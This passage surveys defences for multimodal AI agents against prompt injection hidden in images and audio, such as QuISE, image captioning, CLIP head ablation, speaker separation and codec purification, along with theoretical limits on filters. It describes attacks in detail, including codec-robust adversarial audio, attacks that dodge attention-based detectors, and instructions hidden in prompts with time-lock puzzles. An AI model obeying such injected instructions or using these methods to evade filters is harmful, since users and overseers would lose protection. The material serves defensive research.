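*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) looked for a less destructive edit. On 600 pictures with misleading words added, two VLMs answered questions correctly 57% of the time on average. Blurring, rotating, shrinking or fading the words, or changing their font, raised this only to 65%. Deleting the words or changing their meaning raised it to 87%, close to the 89% on the original pictures. In further tests, replacement words did the least harm when they were unrelated to the question.

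Their filter, QuISE, works like this:

1. The agent's model reads the words in the picture, and an OCR program locates them.
2. The model picks out the words that could affect its answer to the user's question.
3. The filter erases those words and makes two edited pictures, each with a different phrase in the gap. The model has to judge both phrases irrelevant to the question and to the picture.
4. The model answers the question for each edited picture. If the two answers agree, the filter uses that answer. If they differ, it keeps the answer to the original picture.

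Suppose a photo shows a mug with the word "teapot" written on it, and the user asks what the object is. The filter replaces "teapot" with one irrelevant phrase and then with another. The model should answer "mug" both times, so the filter accepts that answer. If the user asks what is printed on the mug, the two answers should differ, so the filter goes back to the original picture.

Across four models and 8,558 attacked pictures, QuISE corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the mistakes caused by the attacks and turned 0.5% to 1.1% of correct answers into wrong ones. These rates don't measure its effect on clean pictures. On three sets of clean photos where the answer didn't depend on text, QuISE caused no loss of accuracy. But on questions about the text in clean pictures, Qwen2.5-VL kept only about 80% of its usual score, and 40% when QuISE used one edited picture instead of two. Deleting the words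 outright worked about as well against attacks but preserved 37 to 42 points less of the score than QuISE did.

An agent that loses a fifth of its reading score would be bad at shopping. The loss probably occurs when the model gives the same wrong answer for different edited pictures. For example, if the user wants the cheapest of five products and the filter replaces the prices, the model may name the first product both times, and the filter will accept that answer.

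Lu and colleagues didn't test QuISE against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could target the obvious second step, in which the model reads the attacker's words while deciding which words matter. If any step fails, the filter uses the answer to the original picture, which still contains the attack.

### Describing the picture instead

A separate model can instead describe each picture, and the agent can work from the description. The agent's model then never receives the seller's image, and a description such as "a white mug with a blue rim" contains no instruction. But it also omits the capacity printed on the base, which may be what the user cares about. *SafeCap* (2026), which trains models to write captions that support safe answers, acknowledges that turning images into text may leave out details needed for a safe decision or make the system less useful.

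A developer can tell the describing model to include all visible text. The description will then contain the price, but it may also contain the seller's instruction as plain text, and Qwen obeyed instructions far more often in that form.

Attackers can also target the model that describes the image. *CaptionFool* (2026) reports perturbations that make captioning models produce a caption of the attacker's choice for any picture. The perturbations worked 94% to 96% of the time and changed only 7 of the 577 patches the model divides a picture into.

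*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024) tested defences for an agent that used a separate captioner. Telling the agent's model to trust the picture over the caption did not help, and paraphrasing the caption helped only a little. Explicitly checking that the caption matched the picture cut the success rate of attacks on the captioner to nearly zero. A different perturbation attack could still succeed in up to 38% of cases. It was computed on CLIP, a family of image encoders that are trained to match pictures with captions and that many VLMs use to process images.

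### Making the encoder worse at reading

Words written in an image easily mislead CLIP encoders. If someone writes "goose" on a photo of a cat, the encoder may classify the photo as a goose. Two methods reduce this problem by finding the attention heads that carry information about written words and switching them off. Attention heads are small units in a network that each select which parts of the input to use.

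In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) wrote text along the bottom of 10,000 photos and measured how much of the class token's attention each head directed at it. The class token is the vector in which CLIP collects its summary of the picture. Starting with the most text-focused head, they removed each head's contribution to the class token if this improved accuracy on photos with misleading words added. They stopped before accuracy on clean photos fell by a full percentage point, or earlier if ten heads in a row brought no improvement. They switched off at most about 10% of the heads, and accuracy rose by up to 22 points on photos from 100 ImageNet classes with misleading words added.

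Attention alone is a rough guide, because a head can look at a word and pass on something else, such as its colour. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, also consider what the head passes on. They draw random directions in the head's output space, on the assumption that some will happen to line up with written words. For each direction and each patch j, they calculate

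Aⱼ × (Vⱼ − F).

A patch's score is Aⱼ(Vⱼ − F), where Aⱼ is the share of attention the patch gets, Vⱼ is how far its features point in a given direction, and F is the attention-weighted average of V over all patches. The score measures how much the attention head's output would move in that direction if the patch got slightly more attention. For example, a patch with 20% of the attention, V = 0.9 and F = 0.4 scores 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.1.

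The method sets negative values to zero, then averages the rest separately over patches with text and patches without. If the averages are 0.06 and 0.02, the head's text score for that direction is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75. The method then switches off heads whose average score is more than one standard deviation above the mean for their layer. It needs 1,280 pictures and takes less than a minute per encoder.

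The table gives the accuracy of five CLIP encoders, from smallest to largest, on RTA-100, a set of photos of objects with misleading labels. Liu, Ye and colleagues ran both methods with the same small set of pictures to make the comparison fair.

| Encoder | Unchanged | Dyslexify | Concept localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 56.3% | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | 54.6% | 66.6% | 68.9% |
| ViT-H/14 | 53.4% | 66.1% | 76.2% |
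| ViT-g/14 | 50.3% | 67.0% | 68.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 61.0% | 67.5% | 75.7% |

Dyslexify's average rises from 67.0% to 68.5% with more pictures to search, still below concept localization's 71.7%. Both methods reduce accuracy only slightly on clean photos of objects.

The gains mostly disappear in full VLMs. Across seven of them, concept localization raised accuracy on mislabelled pictures by 0 to 1.7 points. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, went from 70.1% to 71.7%. One likely reason is that these models use features from every patch instead of a single class token, so written words can reach the language model through many patches. Both methods also need the model's weights, which rules out closed models.

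Even a version that worked on VLMs would suit few agents, because most need to read text in images. A shopping agent, for example, has to read prices. Hufe and colleagues recommend their encoders for uses where the risk of manipulation by text outweighs the value of reading it, and demonstrate them on diagnosing skin lesions.

The tests of QuISE and both encoder methods mostly use objects with misleading labels, where the model can ignore the words and find the right answer in the picture. An agent at a checkout has to read the words on the page, and a seller's injection may be an instruction to act rather than a wrong name for an object. High accuracy on mislabelled objects is therefore weak evidence that a filter would protect such an agent.

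### Simple defences on pages the model must read

*Repeat-After-Me* studies a setting closer to an agent's work, in which users ask questions about scanned documents. Chen and colleagues tested seven simple defences on the images they had refined against three closed models. In the last three defences, GPT-5-mini extracted the document's text, and the model under attack received this text along with the original image. The table shows how often the model still made the attacker's tool call.

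| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Warning to treat words in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Warning to use tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| JPEG at much lower quality | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Downsampling to half resolution, then enlarging | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Extracted text with injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
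| The same, plus a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Unfiltered extracted text between two warnings | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No defence worked well on all three models. Downsampling nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.5 but left Gemini's rate at 57%. Removing injections from the extracted text helped less than one might expect, presumably because the injection was still in the image. Unfiltered text with warnings worked better on every model, which suggests the warnings contributed more than the filtering. With 100 documents per test, a rate of 47% has a margin of error of about 10 points.

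Extracted text lowered the risk in this test but raised it in the test on Qwen. However, the models in this test still had the image, two of the three versions came with warnings, and the injections had been refined to work as pictures.

Chen and colleagues measured only attack success, not how well the models still answered users' questions, so the table doesn't show whether downsampling, for instance, made the small print unreadable. They also didn't adapt the attacks to the defences. Refining the text had made a large difference on GPT-5.5 and Claude, so a search that included the defence would probably restore some of the attacks' success.

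### When the readers disagree

A filter that looks for written instructions in an image relies on reading the same words as the agent. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can fail, using 300 images that each contain two overlaid phrases, one in thin sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. At 512 × 512 pixels, people read both phrases in 96% of the images. Six closed models usually read the outlined phrase, but none read the shaded one in more than 1% of the images, even when their instructions explained where to look. At 64 × 64 pixels, the outlines vanished and the models read the shaded phrase 94% to 100% of the time.

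As with Zhao and colleagues' images, a filter that checks the large version of an image may pass a harmless phrase while the agent reads a different phrase in a small version. A shop can unintentionally create this situation by displaying a seller's 1,408-pixel-wide photo at 176 pixels, which shrinks it by the same factor of eight.

Asking a model to look more carefully for text does not reliably help. When the prompt mentioned a second phrase, some models reported one for nearly every large image, and it was usually unrelated to the real one. A developer reading the filter's log might then find words that were never in the image.

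The size, angle and blur of text also affect models differently. The compliance rates that Balakrishnan and colleagues measured depend on how readily a model complies as well as how well it reads the text, so each model is best compared with itself. Letters 6 pixels high nearly stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from following harmful requests in images, but Qwen3-VL-4B still complied half as often as at its best size. Rotating the text by 30 degrees halved the rates for Claude and Mistral-Large-3 but made no difference to GPT-4o's. Heavy blur cut Claude's rate from 18% to 0.7%, while Qwen's fell only from 43% to 25%. If a filter can't read tiny or blurred text, the agent behind it may still follow that text.

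People can see the shaded phrases that models miss at full size, but they easily overlook the faint writing that worked against Perplexity's browser. So a human check of the screenshot can't replace a check at the agent's own resolution, preferably with the agent's own model.

### The same sentence on two pages

Even if all the readers agree on the words, the filter still has to decide what to do with them. Suppose the user wants to connect a new television to their shopping account. The shop's page shows "Enter the code below to continue" above a code and an empty box, and the agent should type in the code. On another page, a seller has put the same sentence in a product photo, with a code for the seller's own device. Entering that code would give the seller access to the user's account.

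OCR extracts the same sentence from both pages, so a filter that sees only that text must flag both or neither. Covering the words in the image stops the seller but also prevents the user from connecting the television. Describing the page in text has a similar problem, since including the code passes it on in both cases and omitting it leaves the user without the code they need.

QuISE might handle both cases correctly. With the sentence and code in the photo replaced, the agent would probably take the same ordinary next step for both edited pictures, such as opening the product's page, and the filter would accept that. On the shop's page, the two edited pictures might lead to different actions, in which case the agent would go back to the original and enter the code. But both might instead lead it to click "Cancel", and the filter would accept that too.

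The two pages differ in who supplied the words and in whether the user asked to connect a device. A filter that runs on the seller's image file before the browser draws the page can cover the sentence in the image without covering anything on the shop's own page. But if the user later asks the agent to read a setup code from a seller's photo of the box, the filter may have covered the code.

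## Filtering audio

Suppose the shopping agent also takes spoken orders and can listen to the videos that sellers attach to their products. The seller can then attack it in two more ways. The seller can put a spoken instruction in a soundtrack, where anyone can hear it, and hope the agent mistakes it for the user's. Or the seller can compute a change to the sound samples that makes the model produce the seller's text while people still hear the original words. Filters against spoken instructions are designed to identify the speaker. Filters against computed changes mostly compress the sound, as JPEG does with images.

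### Speech that anyone can hear

An attacker can give a spoken instruction without access to the model. Speech recognition doesn't remove harmful commands, because it transcribes them as faithfully as any other speech, as *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) points out.

Models seem less likely to follow instructions in speech than in text. *Render Before Reading*, which turned untrusted text into images, also tried converting it to synthetic speech. Injections succeeded 1.3% of the time on GPT-Audio mini, compared with 27.3% for the same words as text, and 15.8% of the time on Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, compared with 50.5%. But the trusted instructions in this test were always typed. When the user also speaks, the agent can't rely on the difference between typed and spoken input.

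*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this harder case by mixing commands into recordings of a user talking to the agent. The commands were disguised in ten ways, including ultrasound, noise-like distortion and translation into a foreign language. Averaged over 11 models, the agents followed the attacker 49.4% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google has since superseded, did so 69.1% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 27% of the time, but it carried out just 42% of users' commands even without an attack, so the lower rate may simply reflect poorer comprehension. Translation alone worked 72% of the time, and whispering 6%.

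Their filter looks for a second speaker:

1. A separation model splits the recording into a main voice and whatever else is there. If the rest is very quiet, the filter ignores it.
2. A second model turns each track into a vector that describes the voice, and the filter measures how similar the two vectors are.
3. If the voices differ, a speech recogniser transcribes the second track. The filter blocks the input if the transcript contains more than filler sounds and is long enough to be a command.

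The filter cut the average attack success rate from 49.4% to 13.9%, though commands in a foreign language still worked 29% of the time. It blocked at most 1.5% of harmless commands with background noise from a station, street, bus or park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a small meeting room where several people were talking.

Liu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the filter would be less reliable if an attacker who knows about it replayed or cloned the user's voice, which such an attacker could do. The filter also needs both voices in the same recording, so it wouldn't catch a seller's video that plays while the user is silent.

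Other systems try to detect whether speech is meant for the device. The survey *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026) notes that this reduces accidental activation by background speech but doesn't establish who is speaking or what they may ask for. Another survey, *Voice Agents* (2026), points out that even a correctly recognised voice is only evidence of who spoke and doesn't authorise the requested action.

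### How a codec decides what to keep

A codec compresses sound and restores an approximation of it. Common examples are MP3, AAC and Opus, which many internet calls and messaging apps use. Speech usually passes through at least one codec on its way to a voice agent, so compression may happen even if no one intends it as a filter.

Codecs such as MP3 and AAC exploit masking, in which a loud sound stops people from hearing quieter sounds close to it in frequency or time. The encoder cuts the recording into short frames and splits each frame into frequency bands. For each band, it estimates the masking threshold, the level below which nobody would hear an added sound. It then divides the available bits among the bands to keep the rounding error below each band's threshold where it can.

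Suppose the speech in one band is at 60 decibels (dB) and the threshold there is 42 dB. The rounding error has to be 18 dB below the speech. Each extra bit per value halves the rounding step, which lowers the error by about 6 dB, so this band needs about 3 bits per value. In a higher band, the speech is at 30 dB and the threshold is 34 dB. Nobody would hear that speech, so the codec drops it.

If an attacker makes a 32 dB change in the higher band, it disappears along with the speech. A 50 dB change in the lower band largely survives because it is 8 dB above the rounding error, but it is also 8 dB above the masking threshold, so people can hear it. A perfect codec would remove every inaudible change. Real codecs only estimate the threshold, and at high bitrates they have enough bits to keep some inaudible detail.

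Neural codecs learn what to keep instead of following a fixed model of hearing. EnCodec, for example, uses one network to describe the sound as a series of vectors, rounds these to entries in learned lists, and uses a second network to rebuild the sound. Using fewer lists compresses the sound more. According to *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026), strong compression may remove an attack but makes the speech less faithful to the original, while weaker compression may preserve both the attack and the speech quality.

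### Compression as a filter

Early results were encouraging. Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) recount in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* that a 2020 study used MP3 compression to remove perturbations aimed at DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser. WaveGuard, a detector from 2021, exploits the fragility of such perturbations. It transcribes a recording before and after distorting it, and flags the recording if the transcripts differ too much.

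*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2025) tests several filters against an attack on Qwen2-Audio, an open-weight model. The researchers used the model's weights to compute short noises that made it output a chosen phrase, such as a wake word or a request to send money. The attack worked every time when they gave the model the sound file directly.

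The test file was a noise computed for the wake phrase "Hey Qwen", and the model ran ten times per filter setting. With noise reduction at full strength, the original file still succeeded in 70% of runs, and weaker settings didn't stop it at all. Changing the sample rate by 20% didn't affect its success, but larger changes stopped it. EnCodec stopped the attack completely at bitrates from 1.5 to 12 kilobits per second (kbps), but at 24 kbps the original file still worked in half the runs.

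Sadasivan and colleagues called EnCodec the most effective of these filters, but warned that an attacker who knew about a filter could probably adapt to it. They had seen this with time shifts, which stopped an attacker's noise from working unless it had been computed with such shifts included. They didn't report how much EnCodec degraded ordinary speech, and a codec at 1.5 kbps discards a great deal of the signal.

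### A change that the codec keeps

Earlier attacks changed the sound samples directly, and codecs discard much of that change. Roh and colleagues adapted the attack to compression by building the change from features that a neural codec preserves. They needed the target model's weights, and a change computed for one model didn't work on the other two they tested.

One test imitated calls to a bank's voice agent. Each recording contained a routine request, and an attempt succeeded only if the model produced the attacker's exact text, such as approval of a transfer. The table gives the success rates on Qwen2-Audio for 50 recordings. The comparison attack changed the samples directly, was prepared for Opus compression in the same way, and added about the same amount of sound.

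| Codec and bitrate | Change built from what codecs keep | Direct change to the samples |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, 16 kbps | 10% | 2% |
| Opus, 32 kbps | 50% | 16% |
| Opus, 64 kbps | 80% | 24% |
| Opus, 96 kbps | 86% | 22% |
| Opus, 128 kbps | 88% | 26% |
| Opus, 192 kbps | 88% | 26% |
| MP3, 64 kbps | 74% | 22% |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 88% | 24% |
| AAC, 64 to 192 kbps | 2% | 0% |

At the four higher Opus bitrates, the new attack succeeded 85.5% of the time on average, while the direct one never exceeded 26%. The new attack also worked against MP3 compression, which Roh and colleagues hadn't used to compute it.

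They attribute the difference to where the changes lie in the spectrum. The new attack put 88.4% of its energy below 4 kHz, compared with 70.1% for the direct attack. Speech also has most of its energy in that range, and codecs use most of their bits there. Within any one band, Opus preserved the two attacks' changes to a similar degree, fairly well below 400 Hz and poorly above 4 kHz.

This probably isn't the whole explanation. The direct attack did hardly better at 192 kbps, where Opus discards little, than at 64 kbps, so it may have been weak from the start. A run without compression would settle this, but the comparison doesn't include one. The new attack's results are enough on their own to show that ordinary compression can't be relied on.

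The results for AAC are less clear. On the bank calls, AAC reduced the attack's success rate to 2% or less on two of the three models, but on Qwen2.5-Omni the attack still succeeded 54% to 66% of the time. When the attacker hid the change in music, success after AAC ranged from 23% to 89%, depending on the model, task and bitrate. Music let the attack put more of its energy into the lowest frequencies, which codecs preserve best. The attack also had not been prepared for AAC, so the 2% result is little evidence of how well AAC would work against an attacker who expects it.

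Roh and colleagues didn't test EnCodec as a filter, so it's unknown whether their attack would survive the low bitrates that worked for Sadasivan and colleagues.

The change was easy to hear, as the masking example suggests. It had about a quarter of the speech's power, and the speech sounded distorted but stayed intelligible. A quieter version succeeded 48% of the time with Opus at 64 kbps, compared with 80% for the louder one. As with visible changes to a photo, the distortion matters little if no person is paying attention.

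### Other attacks, other weak points

*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) describes an attack that alters the audio of a harmless spoken question about the weather so that a model gives harmful answers. The attack wasn't designed to survive any compression. It is a jailbreak rather than a prompt injection, but the alteration still has to survive the same processing. The table shows how often the attack worked on 23 harmful requests.

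| Processing after the attack | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Phi-4-Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 87.0% | 69.6% |
| Mild noise (20 dB below the signal) | 52.2% | 30.4% | 73.9% |
| Stronger noise (10 dB below the signal) | 26.1% | 34.8% | 65.2% |
| AAC, 128 kbps | 69.6% | 65.2% | 56.5% |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 34.8% | 26.1% | 69.6% |
| MP3, 32 kbps | 30.4% | 21.7% | 43.5% |
| Resampling to 8 kHz | 17.4% | 13.0% | 43.5% |

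On the Qwen models, MP3 did far more against this attack than AAC did, but with Roh and colleagues' bank calls, AAC did more. A developer who chose a codec based on one of these tests could choose the wrong one for the other attack. *Attack-Dependent Robustness* likewise found that the best setting for a neural codec depended on the attack.

In a blind listening test, five people correctly identified the spoken phrase in all 66 altered clips, although the clips may be noticeably distorted, according to the paper.

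Chen, Wang and colleagues made their changes much harder to notice by shaping them like the natural echo of a room. Their attack is a prompt injection in the full sense, because the attacker controls only a recording and doesn't know what the user will ask about it. Across 13 open models, it succeeded 79% to 96% of the time on average, depending on the goal. It also worked on commercial services built on closely related models. Recordings computed using open versions of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini made the hosted versions misuse tools in 58% and 65% of cases, respectively.

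They tested several detectors, but not compression as a filter. One detector, a version of WaveGuard, distorted recordings with resampling, filtering and two other methods, then compared the model's output probabilities before and after. Its AUC for separating attacked from clean recordings stayed below 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Asking the model to check its own answer for signs of injection caught only 28% of attacks and falsely flagged 4% of clean recordings.

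A detector that measured how the model divided its attention between the recording and the user's request caught 93% of attacks. When the attacker weakened the attack's effect on the model's attention to avoid detection, detection fell to 69%, while the attack's success rate dropped by at most 10 points. The detector also needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on closed models.

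Purification has been tested less on voice agents. *De-AntiFake* (2025) divides audio purifiers into simple transformations, which it calls easy to use but not effective, and generative models that rebuild the sound. Diffusion models have done well at cleaning short speech commands. But most of these purifiers were designed for classification, which is very different from following a conversation, as a voice agent must.

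### Time, rooms and telephones

A screenshot reaches the filter all at once, while a recording may run for an hour and contain an attack anywhere. Chen, Wang and colleagues altered 15 seconds of longer recordings, and the attack worked 97% of the time in a one-minute recording and 58% in a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised the success rate to 89%. A filter that checks only samples of a long recording could easily miss such a short passage. In a live conversation, the filter also has to finish before the agent replies, which makes slow purifiers and votes over many noisy copies hard to use.

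Sound can also reach the agent through the air. The loudspeaker, room and microphone each alter it, and together they act as a filter that the attacker has to get past. Sadasivan and colleagues played their noises from a laptop and recorded them on a phone. Noises computed without preparation for these alterations never worked, but with enough preparation they worked every time. The recorded noises were more fragile than the original files, and every change of sample rate stopped them from working. A filter that fails on uploaded files may therefore still help against playback in a room.

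In an ultrasound attack, the microphone itself can turn the inaudible signal into audible frequencies, so removing ultrasound from the recording afterwards is too late. Liu, Li and colleagues found that these attacks weakened noticeably with distance, while commands in a foreign language sometimes still worked from 2 to 5 metres away.

Traditional telephone lines carry only frequencies below about 4 kHz. Resampling to 8 kHz has a similar effect, because a recording with 8,000 samples per second can't represent anything above 4 kHz. Resampling was the most effective step in the table above on both Qwen models. But Roh and colleagues' attack already puts most of its energy below 4 kHz, so a telephone line would probably do much less against it. They name telephone codecs as a possible route for the attack but didn't test one.

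### What a transcript leaves out

A developer can also discard the sound and give the agent a transcript. Any hidden change then has to fool the speech recogniser instead of the agent's model. Attackers have done this, as the early work on DeepSpeech shows, but an attack computed on one model may not work on the other. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* does not test whether its own attack carries over. An audible command still reaches the agent as text, and the models in *Render Before Reading* obeyed commands more often in that form.

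The transcript also loses much of the recording's content. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested recordings in which a cue other than the plain words should change the answer. The table shows how often transcripts made with Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, preserved that cue.

| Cue in the recording | Reached the transcript |
|---|---|
| Tone, hesitation or the speaker's identity | 0 of 150 |
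| A second voice | 1 of 36 |
| A background sound | 2 of 13 |
| Words partly covered by noise | 7 of 7 |

If a user says "great, another one" in a sarcastic voice, an agent working from the transcript might order a second kettle.

How much this matters depends on whether the agent's model would have used the sound. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) found that speech models often retain tone and emotion internally but only partly use them. On a test of emotion in natural speech, removing the acoustic information lowered Qwen2-Audio's score by 18% and Ultravox's by only 3%.

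Transcripts can also get the words wrong. In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), a speech recogniser transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down" in heavy noise, and the text model then output the wrong action. A model that processes the audio directly can often recover the meaning, though in another example it replaced "rap" with "rock". *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) compared the two approaches on spoken Korean questions. With noise, the only direct-audio model in the comparison gave an exactly correct answer about 5.5 percentage points more often.

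The most serious loss for security is the speaker's identity. If someone nearby says "and two of the expensive ones" while the user is ordering, a transcript may merge both voices into one order. A filter that compares voices therefore has to run before the developer discards the audio, and it has to pass on a record of who said what.

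## Whether a filter can remove the attack and keep what the agent needs

Every image and audio filter described so far loses useful detail, lets some attacks through, or both. Better engineering can reduce these problems but can't eliminate both, because the agent has to respond to some of the things an attacker can change.

### The preserved-information argument

Suppose the user wants the cheapest of five kettles. On one version of the shop page, the seller's kettle costs £29 and the cheapest rival costs £25. On another version, the seller's kettle costs £19. The agent should choose the rival kettle on the first page and the seller's kettle on the second.

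The agent receives only what the filter passes on. If the filter turned both pages into the same output, the agent would have nothing to tell them apart and would choose wrongly on at least one. In symbols, if g is the filter, x and x′ are two pages, and the agent chooses correctly on both, then

different correct choices for x and x′ ⇒ g(x) ≠ g(x′).

A useful filter therefore has to preserve the difference in price, so a seller who can turn the first page into the second can change the agent's choice. This argument doesn't depend on how the filter works, so it also applies to filters nobody has invented yet. It applies to audio too, where a filter has to keep "two kettles" distinct from "three kettles".

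The argument doesn't show that a faint perturbation must succeed. In the example, the seller changed the price and the agent responded as it should. A perfect filter would leave attackers only changes like this, which would justify a different choice if they were true. Existing filters are far from perfect, but they can make the change an attacker needs larger, more visible or harder to produce. Their effectiveness varies widely. Against an attacker who knew the filter, the agent was right on 8% of pages with JPEG and 81% with the strongest purifier.

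### Ignoring too much

One way to resist an attack is to make the model ignore every change below a certain size. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed what happens when that size is too large. For an input x, they define

ε*(x) = the size of the smallest change that gives x a different correct label.

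A model that ignores every change up to some limit above ε* also ignores some that matter, but one that resists only changes smaller than ε* may still make mistakes when a larger change leaves the meaning intact.

One experiment tested a handwritten-digit classifier whose accuracy provably stayed at 87% under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, researchers altered digits by hand until most looked like different digits to people. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the altered digits, about the rate expected from guessing, because it kept its original answers, as the proof guaranteed.

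Digits are much simpler than photographs, and nobody can yet make a photo classifier this robust. But in photos too, the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it alters the meaning. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an ℓ2 change of 19. The visible budget that Lin and colleagues used allows a change of up to 77 to the seller's photo, and people still recognised the products.

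A measure of size that solved this would always place inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues proved that such a measure is as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label a new photo by finding the nearest labelled example.

### Where the decision rests

A filter might still do less damage if it left unimportant parts of the page alone. Lin and colleagues had already found that the agent relied on the photo of the wanted product, since blanking it left the agent guessing. To test a narrower filter, they purified only the five product photos, using the stronger setting of their four-step purifier. On clean pages, this reduced the agent's performance 1.05 times as much as purifying the whole page did (95% interval 0.95 to 1.16). Purifying everything except the photos reduced performance by 0.8 points,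 which is within the margin of error.

Photographs containing text gave a similar result. Purifying only the areas with text lowered performance on unattacked images 1.13 times as much as purifying the whole image, while purifying only the other areas caused no measurable drop.

Attacks concentrate in the same places. On these photographs, Lin and colleagues limited a perturbation of 8/255 to the letters and a two-pixel margin around them, and the attack succeeded on 64% of 50 images. When they moved the same shapes to areas without text, it succeeded on 5% of 21 images. The comparison is slightly unfair because the attack on the letters ran for longer. With equal effort, that attack succeeded on 50%, and the difference is still large even for samples this small.

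These results show that a filter can't preserve accuracy by sparing the background, because the damage occurs on the part the agent needs. A better filter has to do less damage there. Sparing the background can still save time, since the five photos cover only 30% of the page.

The results also depend on the task. In this shop, the user asks for a kind of product, so the agent needs evidence from the photo, which the seller controls. If the user instead wants the cheapest of five products that all qualify, the agent needs the prices. A filter could then blur the photos heavily with almost no loss of useful information and leave the prices untouched. Lin and colleagues didn't test such a task.

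A filter can defeat a perturbation without erasing it. After the four-step purifier, a median of 91% of the energy of the coarse perturbations remained in the photo, yet the agent usually chose correctly.

### Rejecting instead of repairing

A filter could reject suspicious photos and not try to clean them. This seems easier, but Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely linked. Suppose a detector accepts a clean photo and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance ε. Anyone can turn it into a classifier that correctly labels every version within ε/2 and never rejects one:

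1. Run the detector on the photo. If it accepts the photo, use its label.
2. If it rejects the photo, search everything within ε/2 for a version it accepts, and use that label.

The search always succeeds, because the clean photo is within ε/2. Any version it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean photo, so the detector labels it correctly. A detector that handles changes of 8 steps therefore implies a classifier that handles changes of 4.

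This classifier would have to search up to 9 to the power of 92,928 versions of the seller's photo within 4 steps, so nobody could run it. A practical detector might therefore exist where no practical classifier does. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr cites evidence that robust classification is limited by a lack of data rather than computing time.

The theorem is most useful as a check on published claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. One detector was reported to have 75% accuracy against changes with an ℓ2 size of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier managed 30%. Most of the 14 had never been tested against an attacker who adapted to them. The proof needs a true distance, so it doesn't cover attacks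 measured by patch size.

### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a limit of a different kind. It concerns text prompts, so the problem isn't peculiar to images. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set but slow to solve. One version asks the solver to start with a number r and square it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. The setter chose n as the product of two secret primes, p and q, and can use a shortcut:

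r^(2^t) mod n = r^e mod n, where e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1).

With p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver has to square ten times to get 16. The setter finds that e = 4 and calculates 2⁴ = 16 directly. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a very large t.

An attacker encrypts a harmful instruction with the solution to a puzzle, so that the puzzle and the encrypted message together look like random numbers. Language models use random numbers to choose their words, so the attacker has a model write an innocent prompt using these numbers. The target model works back from the words to the numbers, solves the puzzle and follows the hidden instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the target model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

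The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, that harmless prompts vary enough to hide a message, and that the filter can't inspect the model's internals. Above all, Ball and colleagues built the target model to behave this way, and acknowledge that it is contrived. The result rules out a fast filter that works for every possible model, but not one that works for the model in a particular shopping agent.

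A related theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts, but only if the hidden message survives the rewriting. The main result also doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model, but Ball and colleagues point out that somebody then has to make sure the filter itself behaves as intended. On the shop page, a filter that can interpret everything the agent can might also follow the seller's instruction.

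More recent theory leaves some room for a defence. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) allows the attacker to submit any input, not just a slightly altered one. It proves that every learnable classification task has either a defence or an attack that fools all defenders and looks natural to them, as long as the winning side has roughly the square of the other's computing power. The proof doesn't show which exists for a task like shopping.

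Gluch and colleagues also constructed a task with many valid answers on which extra computation after the input arrives provably beats any model fixed in advance. This is mildly encouraging, because purifiers also run after the input arrives. But they also cite tests by Croce and colleagues (2022) in which such defences did no better than fixed models once the attacks adapted to them.

### Would anyone notice a visible change?

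Forcing attackers to make visible changes helps only if somebody notices the changes and recognises what they are. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people supervise an agent on pages with 16 kinds of deceptive design, such as preselected settings that work against the user's interests. Supervision helped the agent avoid more of them, but supervising also narrowed people's attention and took mental effort, and the person and agent together still fell for some of the designs.

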